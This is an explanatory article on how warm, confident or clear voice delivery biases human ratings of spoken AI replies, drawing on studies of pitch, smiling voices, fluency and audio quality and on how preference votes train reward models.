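# Listener bias toward warm, expressive delivery in ratings of spoken AI replies

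## What are people judging when they choose between two spoken replies?

Listener bias toward warm, expressive delivery is raters' tendency to score a spoken AI reply higher for how it sounds when the rating should depend on what it says. Developers use such ratings to rank and train voice assistants. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

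Suppose someone asks a voice assistant how many days February will have in 2028. One reply is "Twenty-nine," in a flat, slightly bored voice. The other is "Either twenty-eight or twenty-nine, depending on whether it's a leap year," in a friendly voice. Only the flat reply answers the question, but a listener asked to choose the better reply picks the friendly one. The listener may have liked the voice, or may have liked hearing about leap years and not noticed that the question was still open, and it's impossible to tell which from the vote.

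### Content and delivery

A reply's content is what the speaker says, as a transcript would show it, and its delivery is how the speaker says it, through voice and prosody (the melody, rhythm, loudness and timing of speech).

Warmth can be part of a reply's content or its delivery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models with human ratings, gives two written answers to a person who is panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to stop overthinking it. The other begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful. The second answer is warmer even as text, so its warmth is part of the content. Warm delivery is a voice that listeners hear as friendly or caring, which a transcript would not show. Expressive delivery has marked variation in pitch, loudness and timing, so a furious speaker can be very expressive without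 sounding warm.

Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. It follows the fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (cycles per second). The systematic review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) gives average speaking values of 100–120 Hz for men and 200–240 Hz for women. Individuals vary widely around those averages; *The siren song of vocal fundamental frequency for romantic relationships* gives typical ranges of 75–150 Hz for men and 150–300 Hz for women. Pitch also varied with the task in *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, where women averaged 189 Hz when reading aloud and 171 Hz in phone interviews, while men averaged 123 Hz when reading and 133 Hz in interviews.

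Average pitch and pitch variation are separate, so a low voice can still be lively. Researchers often measure variation in semitones, the steps of a piano keyboard, because listeners hear pitch changes as ratios. A man's voice rising from 100 to 120 Hz and a woman's rising from 200 to 240 Hz both go up by about three semitones.

Delivery also includes loudness, speaking rate, pauses and voice quality. Loudness depends on the size of the air-pressure changes, measured in decibels. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues put the speaking rate in English at about four to six syllables a second. The position of a pause matters as well as its length, because a gap between clauses sounds like planning, while one in the middle of a clause sounds as if the speaker is having trouble. Voice quality covers breathiness, roughness and hoarseness, which are features of the voice more than of the melody.

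### Two ways to produce a spoken reply

Many voice assistants are a chain of parts, which engineers call a cascade. A speech recogniser turns the user's question into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes this as the design of most practical systems.

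In a cascade, the words exist before the voice does, so either is easy to change separately. The programming interface in OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide has one field for the text and another for instructions about manner, and the guide's example asks for a cheerful and positive tone. A developer can make the same answer sound bored or delighted, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers can also keep the wording fixed and compare only the delivery. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, had six commercial text-to-speech systems speak the same 120 customer-service lines, so the wording couldn't explain why listeners preferred one recording to another.

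The alternative is a single model that generates speech directly. Such a model typically produces both text tokens, which are pieces of words, and speech tokens, which are short codes for slices of sound. Some designs alternate the two in one stream and others generate them in parallel, but often the same network weights produce both. If the model answers the same question twice, the content and delivery may change together.

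In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) sampled about eight spoken replies to each of 40 prompts and asked people to score every reply from 1 to 5, once for meaning (from the transcript alone) and once for sound (from the audio, ignoring factual correctness). For the VITA-Audio model, the scores for replies to the same prompt had an average variance of 1.07 on meaning and 0.39 on sound. The replies varied more in meaning than in sound, but because they varied in both, a listener comparing two of them cannot hold either constant.

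The boundary between the designs has blurred. OpenAI's GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time and handles the conversation itself, but it sends questions that need search or harder reasoning to a separate model and then speaks the result. For those questions, part of the content comes from one model and the delivery from another, and both can shape the exact wording.

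### From a vote to a training signal

A pairwise rating is a judgment of which of two replies is better. People find making this judgment easier than writing a good reply, and usually easier than scoring a single reply out of ten. A collection of these ratings is called preference data.

In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a large, live comparison of spoken replies run by the data company Scale. A user speaks a request during an ordinary chat, hears replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Voters must play at least three seconds of each reply. They can then tick reasons for disliking the losing model: it misheard them, its response was insufficient, or it sounded worse. Those reasons help developers find faults, but the ranking uses only the votes.

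To turn votes into scores, Gosai and colleagues and most others in the field use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a strength s, and the gap between two strengths sets the odds of a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

If the strengths are equal, each reply wins half the time. If 75 of 100 listeners choose the friendly February reply over the flat one, the odds are 3 to 1, so the friendly reply's strength is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If the flat reply beats a third reply by 2 to 1, the gap between those two is about 0.69. The gaps add up to 1.79, so the model predicts that the friendly reply would beat the third one 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. The formula has no term for listeners' reasons, so the arithmetic is the same whether the 75 were charmed or persuaded.

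A reward model extends this to replies that no one has rated. It is usually a neural network that gives each reply a single score, trained until the gaps between scores match the votes under the same formula. Developers then have the assistant generate many replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely, a step called preference training. The human raters are no longer involved at this stage, but the scores still reflect whatever they liked, for whatever reason.

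Lambert's course lecture, *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things a reward model combines into that one number, along with the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used. With spoken replies, the voice also affects the score. *SDiaReward* (2026) presents a reward model for spoken dialogue, trained on preference pairs, and concludes that the model learned a general measure of relative expressiveness. That makes it useful for choosing the livelier of two recordings, but its score doesn't show that the livelier reply is the better answer. How much a liking for a voice affects the reward depends on the make-up of the training pairs.

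### When delivery is the point, and when it is an error

Whether the friendly February reply deserved its vote depends on what the listener was supposed to judge. In a separate test of their trained model against the original, Chen and colleagues asked raters three questions about every pair of spoken replies, and each question needs different treatment.

One question was which reply had the more natural prosody, fluency and emotional tone. Raters are supposed to judge delivery here, so it isn't bias when a warm voice does well on a question about warmth. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy in AI models, has a similar question about how supportive a reply sounds, and the description of the top grade includes a "warm, calm tone". Girard and colleagues asked one group of listeners which agent sounded more like a real person.

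Another question was about overall preference, or which reply the rater would choose as an end user, considering both content and delivery. Delivery legitimately counts here, since users have to listen to the replies. Girard and colleagues' second group answered this kind of question when they said which agent they would prefer to talk to, and voters in *Voice Showdown* answer it too.

The remaining question was about helpfulness, meaning whether the reply followed the request and made logical sense. Chen and colleagues told raters to "ignore voice pleasantness unless it prevents understanding". If the pleasanter voice wins votes here, that is an error, as it would be on a question about truth. This is delivery bias, the effect of delivery on a rating meant to measure something that doesn't depend on delivery, such as correctness. In principle, researchers can test for it by recording one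 transcript in two deliveries that are equally easy to follow and asking raters which recording is more accurate. Unbiased raters would call it a tie or split evenly. A consistent lean toward the warmer recording is the bias, and its size is the distance from an even split.

Raters told to ignore the voice may still be influenced by it. Chen and colleagues' trained model beat the original in 63.8% of comparisons on helpfulness, 66.2% on naturalness and 68.8% overall. These rates could be close because the model improved in both respects, or because liking the voice made raters more likely to vote for the model on helpfulness. The model's average score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, scored from text alone, rose from 55.0 to 57.6, so some of the improvement in content was real, but the votes don't show how much of the model's margin came from better content.

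How a rating is used matters as much as how the question is worded. An overall preference vote is a sound record of what people liked, but it is misleading when read as a measure of correctness. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the two separately in its Speech Agent Arena, where people make live calls to two hidden models. According to its *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, callers vote for the conversation they preferred, and a separate check establishes whether the model made the right booking or order. In its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the most preferred model completed 74.6% of its tasks, while the model with the best completion rate, 94.7%, came ninth on preference. Those models differ in speed, turn-taking and wording, so the gap can't be attributed to delivery. It does show that a reader would be wrong to treat the preference ranking as a ranking of competence.

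The single "better" button in the February case doesn't specify what listeners should judge. Some will choose the reply they liked and others the one they thought was right, so the preference data will mix the two judgments in unknown proportions.

### Does a spoken reply have any quality apart from its delivery?

One objection is that this sorting treats speech as text with a voice added. On this view, a spoken reply has no quality apart from how it sounds, because people never hear the content without a voice.

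Defining content as what the transcript shows is convenient, but it leaves out some of the meaning that delivery carries. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators for synthetic speech, describes how intonation distinguishes questions from statements and how stress depends on the structure of the information. In "take the white tablet first", stress on "white" warns against taking some other tablet, while stress on "first" emphasizes the order. A system that stresses the wrong word gives a worse instruction, even though the transcript is the same, so a rater who marks it down has caught a fault in the meaning. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice systems, makes a similar point about users, who may agree in words while their tone signals reluctance. An unintelligible reply is also useless whatever its transcript says, which is why Chen and colleagues included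 an exception in their instructions.

But the objection doesn't apply to the friendly February reply, because "either twenty-eight or twenty-nine" isn't an answer, whatever the intonation. If a change in delivery leaves the claim the same and the listener can follow both versions, it shouldn't affect a rating of correctness.

In a cascade, a confident tone is at best weak evidence that a reply is correct, though it might be reasonable to treat tone as evidence when a person is speaking, since people who sound sure sometimes have grounds to be. Girard and colleagues point out that the text-to-speech system generates speech with little or no context about the conversation. Its cheerful tone may come from a line in a settings field, and it would read a wrong date in the same confident tone as a right one. A single speech model could in principle sound less certain when it is more likely to be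 wrong, but a listener has no reason to assume that it does.

Helpfulness is harder to separate from delivery than correctness is. For Lambert's panicking presenter, a calm voice may be a large part of the help, so a rater who gives it credit isn't obviously mistaken. Someone who only wants to know how many days February has doesn't need the voice to be calm.

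## Do pitch and a smiling voice make a speaker seem trustworthy?

Listeners usually rate a happy-sounding speaker as more trustworthy. Pitch has no consistent effect, since high voices seem more trustworthy in some experiments and low voices in others. When listeners have to hand over money, a happy voice makes much less difference than it does to their ratings, and in one experiment it made no detectable difference.

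### What 24 studies found

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed 24 studies published between 2012 and 2024. According to their table, 14 used human speakers and 10 used voice agents, which included assistants, robots and animated characters. In most of the studies, people heard a short recording and rated how trustworthy the speaker sounded, often from 1 to 7. The reviewers did not pool the results, so they give the direction of each effect but no average size.

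Twenty-one of the studies examined pitch, and their results conflict. Eleven of them used human speakers. Of those eleven, four found that listeners trusted lower voices more, and two found that they trusted higher voices more, though one of the two found this only for men. Four found no reliable effect, and in the remaining study the direction of the effect depended on the speaker's words.

Of ten voice-agent studies, six linked higher pitch with more trust, one linked lower pitch with more trust, and three found no link. Two of the ten, including one of the six, measured the pitch of the listener's own voice while talking to the agent. That leaves five in favour of a higher-pitched agent, and none of them changed average pitch alone. In two, the agent also spoke faster, in one it had a wider pitch range, in one it smiled, and the last study compared 12 women whose voices differed in many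 ways.

Pitch movement within a word or phrase was a somewhat better predictor of how trustworthy a speaker seemed, and three of the human studies found that it mattered. In one, listeners trusted a "hello" that started high, dipped and rose again.

There is less evidence on other features. British listeners in one study and Singaporean listeners in another trusted breathier or rougher voices more, while Spanish listeners judging Scottish voices trusted clearer ones more. Listeners trusted clips of two or three seconds more than a single vowel or word in both studies that compared them. Faster speakers often seemed more trustworthy. An agent in a café scenario did better with a louder voice, though that voice was also faster and higher-pitched, while an agent giving mental-health advice did slightly better when it spoke softly.

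Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues conclude that pitch alone is unreliable, and that the results make more sense when researchers consider several vocal features together with the situation. For example, a fast, high voice with varied pitch suits a fire drill because it sounds urgent, while a lower voice seems to suit a political speech. This is plausible, but the reviewers sorted the studies into seven situations, six of which contain four studies or fewer. With so few studies in most groups, it is easy to find a situation that seems to explain any result. Only six of the 24 studies clearly defined trust, so listeners may have been answering different questions.

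### An impression from one word

People need very little speech to form an opinion of a speaker. In *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) recorded 32 men and 32 women from Scotland reading a passage and extracted the word "hello", about four-tenths of a second of speech. They then asked 320 people to rate the voices online. Each person rated only one trait, such as warmth, competence or dominance, on a nine-point scale, so their opinion of a speaker's warmth couldn't affect their rating of the same speaker's honesty.

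Voices that one group found trustworthy were still the ones that other groups found likeable and warm. These traits formed a trust dimension that was largely separate from dominance, and the two dimensions accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. For male speakers, competence correlated with both trust (0.70) and dominance (0.63). For female speakers, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.20, so a woman who sounded warm usually sounded competent as well.

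McAleer and colleagues describe the listeners as highly consistent, but this applies to their average ratings. For trustworthiness, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how stable an average rating is, was 0.93 across 28 listeners. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between one listener and another. A shared preference for certain voices could therefore be hard to detect in a single vote but still clearly affect the overall result across thousands of votes.

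Higher average pitch helped to predict trust in men's voices, but in women's voices the amount of pitch movement was predictive instead. McAleer and colleagues interpret this as a liking for a "hello" that rises on the second syllable. These are correlations across 32 natural voices of each sex, though, and men with higher voices may differ from other men in ways the researchers did not measure.

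### Why high pitch wins in some experiments and low pitch in others

Researchers can isolate pitch by altering it digitally and leaving the rest of the recording alone. Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016) did this with recordings of four men and four women saying a string of vowels in *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*. The women's voices averaged 251 Hz when raised and 190 Hz when lowered, a gap of about five semitones. The men's averaged 137 and 82 Hz, about nine semitones apart. Twenty-seven blind and 23 sighted people rated either the men or the women from 1 to 7.

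Listeners judged the lowered voices more competent and more trustworthy, whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Warmth ratings fell, but only for women. Among sighted listeners, lowering the women's voices raised the average competence rating from 3.50 to 4.75 and trustworthiness from 3.77 to 4.83, while warmth fell from 4.58 to 4.21. Blind listeners gave similar ratings, except that lowering a woman's pitch raised her trustworthiness rating much less (3.65 to 3.95). McAleer's finding that warmth and trust go together therefore doesn't hold when only pitch changes.

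The two experiments also found opposite effects of pitch for men. McAleer's listeners trusted higher-pitched men more, while Oleszkiewicz's trusted lower-pitched men more. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues suggest that the task may explain such conflicts. In studies of English speech, people who rated voices one at a time tended to favour higher pitch, while people who chose between two versions favoured lower pitch. If this pattern holds generally, it matters a good deal for spoken AI replies, since developers often ask listeners to choose between two replies.

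Whether listeners compare voices or rate them one at a time doesn't seem to explain the mixed results on pitch. Schild, Stern and Zettler's *Linking men's voice pitch to actual and perceived trustworthiness across domains* lists five studies in which people chose between altered versions of men's voices. Listeners preferred lower pitch in two studies, higher pitch in one, and neither in the other two. Oleszkiewicz's listeners rated voices one at a time and still preferred lower pitch.

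A more promising explanation is that people trust different speakers with different things. According to *Men's voice pitch influences women's trusting behavior*, women tend to trust low-voiced men as political leaders and high-voiced men as partners. In the paper's own experiment, a woman could either let a man divide a sum of money or end the game and take less than half herself. Women were more willing to trust the men whose voices the researchers had raised in pitch.

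The effect of pitch also depends on what the speaker says. In an experiment by Jillian O'Connor and Pat Barclay, described in the University of Guelph's *Women View Lower Voices as Less Trustworthy, U of G Study Finds* (2018), women distrusted low-voiced men most when the men said words such as "corrupt" or "cheat". Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues report that women trusted the lower voices more when the words were kinder. A deep voice may sound threatening when the message is hostile and reassuring when it is friendly.

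In *Higher-pitched voices are perceived as financially trustworthy* (*British Journal of Psychology*, June 2025), O'Connor later tested whether the amount of financial risk could explain the conflict. Dolan (2025) describes the study in *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money*. O'Connor asked 118 students to judge 48 recordings of vowels or the word "hello", with the pitch shifted slightly up or down. The students preferred higher-pitched partners and sent them more money, whether the speaker was a man or a woman and whether the risk was high or low. They also returned more money to higher-pitched speakers when they had nothing to gain by it. They thought people with lower voices were more likely to gamble. However, all the money was imaginary, and most of the students were young women.

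| Study | What listeners judged | Pitch favoured in men | Pitch favoured in women |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleer and colleagues | Trustworthiness | Higher | Neither |
| Oleszkiewicz and colleagues | Trustworthiness | Lower | Lower |
| Oleszkiewicz and colleagues | Competence | Lower | Lower |
| Oleszkiewicz and colleagues | Warmth | Neither | Higher |
| O'Connor | Whom to trust with money | Higher | Higher |

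Listeners may also judge pitch against what they expect from a man or a woman. Lavan (2023), in *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, found that people form impressions of a speaker's age and gender before they form one of trustworthiness. A pitch of 180 Hz is high for a man and low for a woman, so it may not have the same effect for both.

### A happy tone matters more than a lively one

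*Angry, old, male* (Schirmer, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) compared pitch with emotional tone in the same recordings. Twenty Singaporeans with acting experience spoke two bland sentences, such as "The message reached its target", in 13 ways that included happy, angry, proud and doubtful. Eighty listeners, half aged 60 or over, rated the trustworthiness of all 520 recordings. A separate group of 30 had rated how positive and how energetic each sounded.

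Listeners gave higher trust ratings to recordings that sounded more positive. An increase of one standard deviation in how positive a recording sounded multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.9. How energetic it sounded and how much its pitch varied made no consistent difference. These listeners were responding to warmth or something close to it, and expressive delivery did not increase trust unless it also sounded positive.

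Higher average pitch slightly reduced trust, but the effect was reliable for only one of the two sentences. The result is also fragile, because it appeared only after Schirmer and colleagues cleaned their data. They had retracted an earlier version of the paper because their acoustic measurements included stretches of speech in which the vocal folds were not vibrating. The finding about positive tone was in both versions. The positive recordings were higher in pitch than the negative ones, so if higher pitch reduces trust at all, something else in a happy voice outweighs that effect.

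### How a smile changes the sound of speech

The buzz of the vocal folds travels through the throat and mouth, which strengthen some of its frequencies more than others. Phoneticians call these strengthened frequencies formants.

Smiling pulls back the corners of the mouth, which shortens the tube between the vocal folds and the lips. A shorter tube resonates at higher frequencies, so the voice sounds brighter even if the pitch stays the same. As a rough guide, shortening a plain 17.5 cm tube, closed at one end, by one centimetre raises its lowest resonance from about 500 Hz to about 530 Hz, and the higher ones also rise by 6%.

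A smiling voice is usually higher in pitch too. Shortening the vocal tract doesn't by itself make the vocal folds vibrate much faster, so the rise probably comes from a change in how an amused person uses the larynx. In *The impact of voice on trust attributions* (Torre, 2017), a doctoral thesis, four women read sentences in their ordinary voices and then again while sounding amused, helped by funny videos. Their average pitch rose from 191 to 206 Hz, a little over one semitone, and they spoke slightly faster. Listeners rated the amused recordings 4.9 out of 7 for happiness and the ordinary ones 3.4.

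Torre gives two reasons why a smile might lead to trust. One is a halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality assume others come with it. The other is that people who show their feelings may seem bad at hiding them, and so less likely to deceive. The second reason hardly applies to a text-to-speech system, which has no feelings to reveal, but listeners might react the same way out of habit.

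### What a smile is worth in money

Listeners risk nothing when they rate a speaker's trustworthiness, so some researchers use an investment game to see whether people act on their impressions. In each round, the player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the partner decides how much to send back. If the player invests £4, the partner receives £12. Sending back £6 leaves both of them better off, while sending back £2 takes advantage of the player. The amount invested measures trust, and repeated rounds show how it changes with experience. The partner is normally a computer program with a recorded voice.

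Torre, Goslin and White (2020), in *If your device could smile*, used the game to test whether a smiling voice keeps its appeal when the speaker behaves badly. The details here come from Torre's thesis, which reports what is almost certainly the same experiment, with 108 listeners and the same four speakers. The players were British students, mostly women, with a median age of 19. Each played two games of 20 rounds and heard a new sentence from the partner every round. One partner had a standard southern English accent and the other a Birmingham accent, and one of the two smiled. The program made each partner either generous, returning more than the player had invested, or mean, returning less.

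Players invested an average of £3.41 a round with mean partners who had a smiling voice and £3.20 with mean partners who didn't. This contradicts one theory of emotion, which predicts that a mean partner's smile will backfire because the player will take it as pleasure at their loss. Across all the games, players invested an average of £4.58 with smiling partners and £4.38 with unsmiling ones, a difference of about 5%. With generous partners alone, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Torre, Goslin and White conclude that a smiling voice keeps its benefit even when the listener has clear evidence that the speaker can't be trusted.

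The figures in the thesis make that conclusion look less secure. Among mean partners, the whole advantage came from the southern accent, where a smile raised the average amount received from £2.84 to £3.27. The Birmingham partner received £3.56 with or without a smile. A technical error also assigned one Birmingham speaker to all the generous games and the other to all the mean ones, so the effects of speaker and behaviour cannot be separated for that accent. When Torre analysed the southern speakers on their own, the smile had no significant effect, although that analysis used only half the data. The degrees of freedom also indicate that the test for mean partners treated some 2,140 rounds from only 107 games as independent observations, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

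Even at face value, the smile had far less effect than generosity on how much money players gave their partners. Players gave generous partners £2.32 more per round than mean ones, but smiling partners only 20p more than unsmiling ones, less than a tenth as much. The smile mattered relatively more in the questionnaire after each game, where players rated their partner's honesty and sincerity on a seven-point scale. They rated generous partners 1.58 points higher than mean ones and smiling partners 0.52 points higher than unsmiling ones, a third as much.

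### When people say they trust a voice but don't pay for it

Knight, Lavan, Torre and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, found an even wider gap between ratings and money. To remove the effects of accent and wording, they used one man with a standard southern English accent saying short phrases such as "Hello, get ready" in a cheerful or a neutral voice. The cheerful voice was much higher in pitch, at 160 Hz compared with 117 Hz. Listeners who heard only one version rated the cheerful voice 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral voice 4.17.

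Eighty other people then played 20 rounds with one of the two voices, investing up to 10 units each round. Generous partners returned between 120% and 240% of the investment, and mean ones between nothing and 120%. With a generous partner, players invested 7.68 units on average if the voice was cheerful and 7.61 if it was neutral. With a mean partner, they invested 4.00 if it was cheerful and 4.46 if it was neutral. In the first round, before players knew how the partner would behave, they invested slightly more with the cheerful voice, but the difference could easily have been chance. Over the whole game, the evidence was about ten to one in favour of an explanation that left out the voice.

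This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out one as small as Torre's. With 40 players per voice and investments that varied this much, the difference between the two averages is uncertain by about 0.6 units either way, and a 5% advantage would be about 0.3 units.

The experiments also differed in ways that could matter. Torre's partners talked about the game and made promises about repaying trust, and tone may have more influence when it supports a claim. Torre's players also heard both a smiling and an unsmiling partner, while Knight's heard only one voice. People who choose between two spoken AI replies can also compare two deliveries, and the replies usually make claims, so their situation is closer to Torre's.

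With pitch, too, what listeners say differs from what they do with money. Oleszkiewicz's listeners said that lower voices were more trustworthy, but O'Connor's sent more imaginary money to higher ones. Knight and colleagues warn against using ratings to predict how people will behave towards a voice. That is a serious problem for anyone studying trust, but developers train speech models on what raters say, so a preference that disappears when money is at stake would still affect the training data.

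### Do the findings carry over to synthetic voices?

Much of the research on "voice agents" used recordings of people. Torre's partners were human speakers presented to players as virtual characters, and the urgent voice in the fire drill was a human recording. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues list two studies that raised or lowered the average pitch of synthetic voices (Goodman and Mayhorn, with 47 listeners, and Tolmeijer and colleagues, with 234). Neither found an effect on trust. Narrowing the pitch range may have an effect. In a small study by Muralidharan and colleagues, synthetic voices with a narrow pitch range and an added echo-like delay sounded more like machines, and listeners trusted them less.

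Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) tested emotional tone more directly in *Building Trust Through Voice*. They asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. Each person heard one type of synthetic voice, made with Microsoft's speech software. The voices read favourable reviews in a positive or neutral tone and unfavourable reviews in a negative or neutral tone. The positive and neutral voices did equally well. Listeners found both more attractive than the negative voices, and they placed more trust in assistants whose voices they found attractive.

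The sad or frustrated voice did worst, but the cheerful voice did no better than the neutral one. Some participants said they liked the friendliness, while others preferred the neutral voice because it seemed to give facts rather than opinions. The study never paired a favourable product review with a negative tone or an unfavourable one with a positive tone. This weakens its comparison of happy and unhappy voices, which depends partly on a statistical adjustment for what the reviews said. The link between attractiveness and trust is also only a correlation, so people who already trusted the assistant may have liked its voice more.

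In all these experiments, listeners rated the speaker or the assistant. A listener can trust a speaker and still notice a wrong answer, so a higher trust rating for a smiling voice doesn't by itself show delivery bias in ratings of the answer.

The recordings were also much shorter than most AI replies. Belin, Boehme and McAleer (2017), in *The sound of trustworthiness*, caution that their results come from the word "hello" and may not apply to longer speech. However, Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer (2018), in *Judgements of a speaker's personality are correlated across differing content*, found that speakers who seemed trustworthy from one word also tended to seem trustworthy from a sentence. But a sentence lasts only about three seconds, and an assistant may talk for a minute.

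Many of the experiments used only a handful of speakers, so it is hard to separate the effect of a smile or a raised pitch from the peculiarities of one person's voice. The listeners were not very varied either. Of the 22 studies in the review whose location is known, 19 took place in Europe or North America, and many recruited students. Language may matter too. In *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages*, Baus, McAleer and colleagues (2019) repeated the "hello" experiment with Spanish listeners, using "hola" as well as the original Scottish recordings. Average pitch no longer predicted whom the listeners trusted.

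## Does fluent, confident speech make the content seem better?

Fluent, confident speech often makes the content seem better, though usually only a little. People tend to rate the same words as more accurate, important or convincing when the speaker sounds sure and the recording is clear. A friendly tone helps less consistently, and in one experiment it made factual claims less believable. Some of the evidence covers only impressions of the speaker, who may seem more competent without the message seeming any truer.

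### What certainty sounds like

People who are unsure of an answer tend to speak more quietly and end on a rising pitch, and they often slow down, pause or say "um". Listeners notice this, but these features usually occur together, so it's hard to tell which ones listeners are responding to. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, separated them using reverse correlation. They randomly altered the pitch, loudness and timing within recordings of made-up words. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs, each with two versions of the same word in the same voice, and chose the version that sounded more certain. In another session, a week apart, they chose the one that sounded more dishonest. The random changes cancel out on average, so any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected versions shows what the listeners were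 responding to.

A word sounded certain if its pitch fell towards the end, its opening was loud and the speaker said it quickly. Steady pitch and timing helped too. Average pitch made no reliable difference, which may be one reason studies of pitch and trust disagree so much. Goupil and colleagues report their results as Cohen's d, an average effect divided by its standard deviation, which was 0.67 for speed and 0.62 for steady pitch. Here, d measures how consistent each effect was across listeners, not how much more certain a word sounded.

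Nearly the same pattern made a word sound honest. When listeners judged a pair in both sessions, they picked the same version as certain and as honest 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even on a single question, they repeated their answer only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty when the same pair came up twice. Agreement of 61% is fairly high given that inconsistency, so the two impressions overlap a good deal, although they aren't identical.

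The overlap depends on whether listeners suspect the speaker of pretending. Goupil and colleagues applied the patterns to recordings and told 20 people that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty. Seventeen rated the confident pattern as more certain, and nobody did the reverse. Another 20 believed they were listening to poker players who might be bluffing. Eight of them thought the doubtful-sounding players were lying, seven thought the confident-sounding ones were, and five showed no clear tendency.

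Listeners also knew little about how they judged confidence. When Goupil and colleagues asked what a confident speaker sounds like, most people mentioned a low voice, which had made no difference in the first experiment. They disagreed about whether pitch should rise or fall. A rater who can't identify the features that make a voice sound sure will probably find it hard to ignore them when asked to.

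Goupil and colleagues think the pattern comes from mental effort. Thinking hard tends to slow speech down, make its timing uneven and tighten the vocal folds, so smooth speech is a reasonable sign that the answer came easily. English and Spanish speakers judged the recordings much as French speakers did, which fits this idea, although all three languages are European.

The recordings in these experiments were single meaningless words, so they couldn't be right or wrong. Studies of real speech have found a similar effect of speed, at least on ratings of the speaker. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues, in the review described earlier, cite work in which faster talkers seemed more competent and credible. But speech can be too fast. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, interviewed people who had just listened to synthetic Mandarin voices.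 The listeners disliked fast speech as well as awkward pauses, and one took the pauses as a sign that the speaker had forgotten something or wasn't credible.

### The same words, delivered well and badly

In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. Both videos used the same lecturer and the same script. In one, the lecturer stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the lecturer read haltingly and kept looking down. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount when tested.

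Most studies of delivery lack an objective test like this one. If listeners only rate a talk, a higher rating for the fluent version could mean they learned more from it. In this study they hadn't, so their extra confidence was unjustified.

Later experiments used longer lectures. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, filmed one instructor giving a 22-minute lecture in a strong, confident manner and in a hesitant one. Students rated the instructor higher in the confident version, but their test scores were not consistently higher. The title of a 2018 follow-up by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, gives its main result. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluent delivery in online lectures also improved students' opinions of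 the instructor and of their own learning without affecting what they learned.

A doubtful delivery may help memory slightly. In another of Goupil's experiments, 40 people heard lists of made-up words and then had to recognise one of them. They did a little better with words spoken in the doubtful pattern, perhaps because an unusual delivery attracts attention.

In the lecture videos, posture and eye contact can change along with the voice. Audio quality is easier to isolate, because the researcher can degrade a finished recording without changing anything the speaker did. Newman and Schwarz did this in *Good Sound, Good Research*, using conference talks in one experiment and interviews from the American radio programme *Science Friday* in another. People who heard the poor-quality versions thought less of both the researcher and the research. Schwarz told Scientific American that listeners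 found the same researcher less qualified and assumed that the work was less important. The quality of a recording has no bearing on the importance of the research, so this is a clear case of delivery affecting a judgment of content.

Audio quality can also affect how people judge courtroom evidence. In three experiments by Bild and colleagues (2021), a total of 593 people listened to one witness in good audio and another in poor audio. They rated the poorly recorded witness as less credible, reliable and trustworthy (d = 0.32 in one experiment and 0.55 in another), and gave that witness's evidence less weight when deciding whether the defendant was guilty. But they also remembered fewer of the key facts from the poor recording (d = 0.44), so they may have discounted the evidence partly because they had taken in less of it. That would be a sensible reaction to missing information rather than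 delivery bias.

The effect extends to computer-generated voices. Robert Walter, Joan Ongchoco and Brian Scholl of Yale made clear and tinny versions of the same recordings, including a job interview and an insurance claim, and played only one recording to each listener (Michigan Public, 2025). Listeners were less willing to hire a job applicant with a tinny voice (d = 0.35 for a human voice and 0.43 for a computer voice). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that someone who heard the clear computer voice would give a higher rating than someone who heard the tinny one about 62% of the time. The effect on perceived intelligence was smaller (d = 0.20, or about 56%). However, listeners were rating the speaker, and a job applicant's words are partly evidence of their ability.

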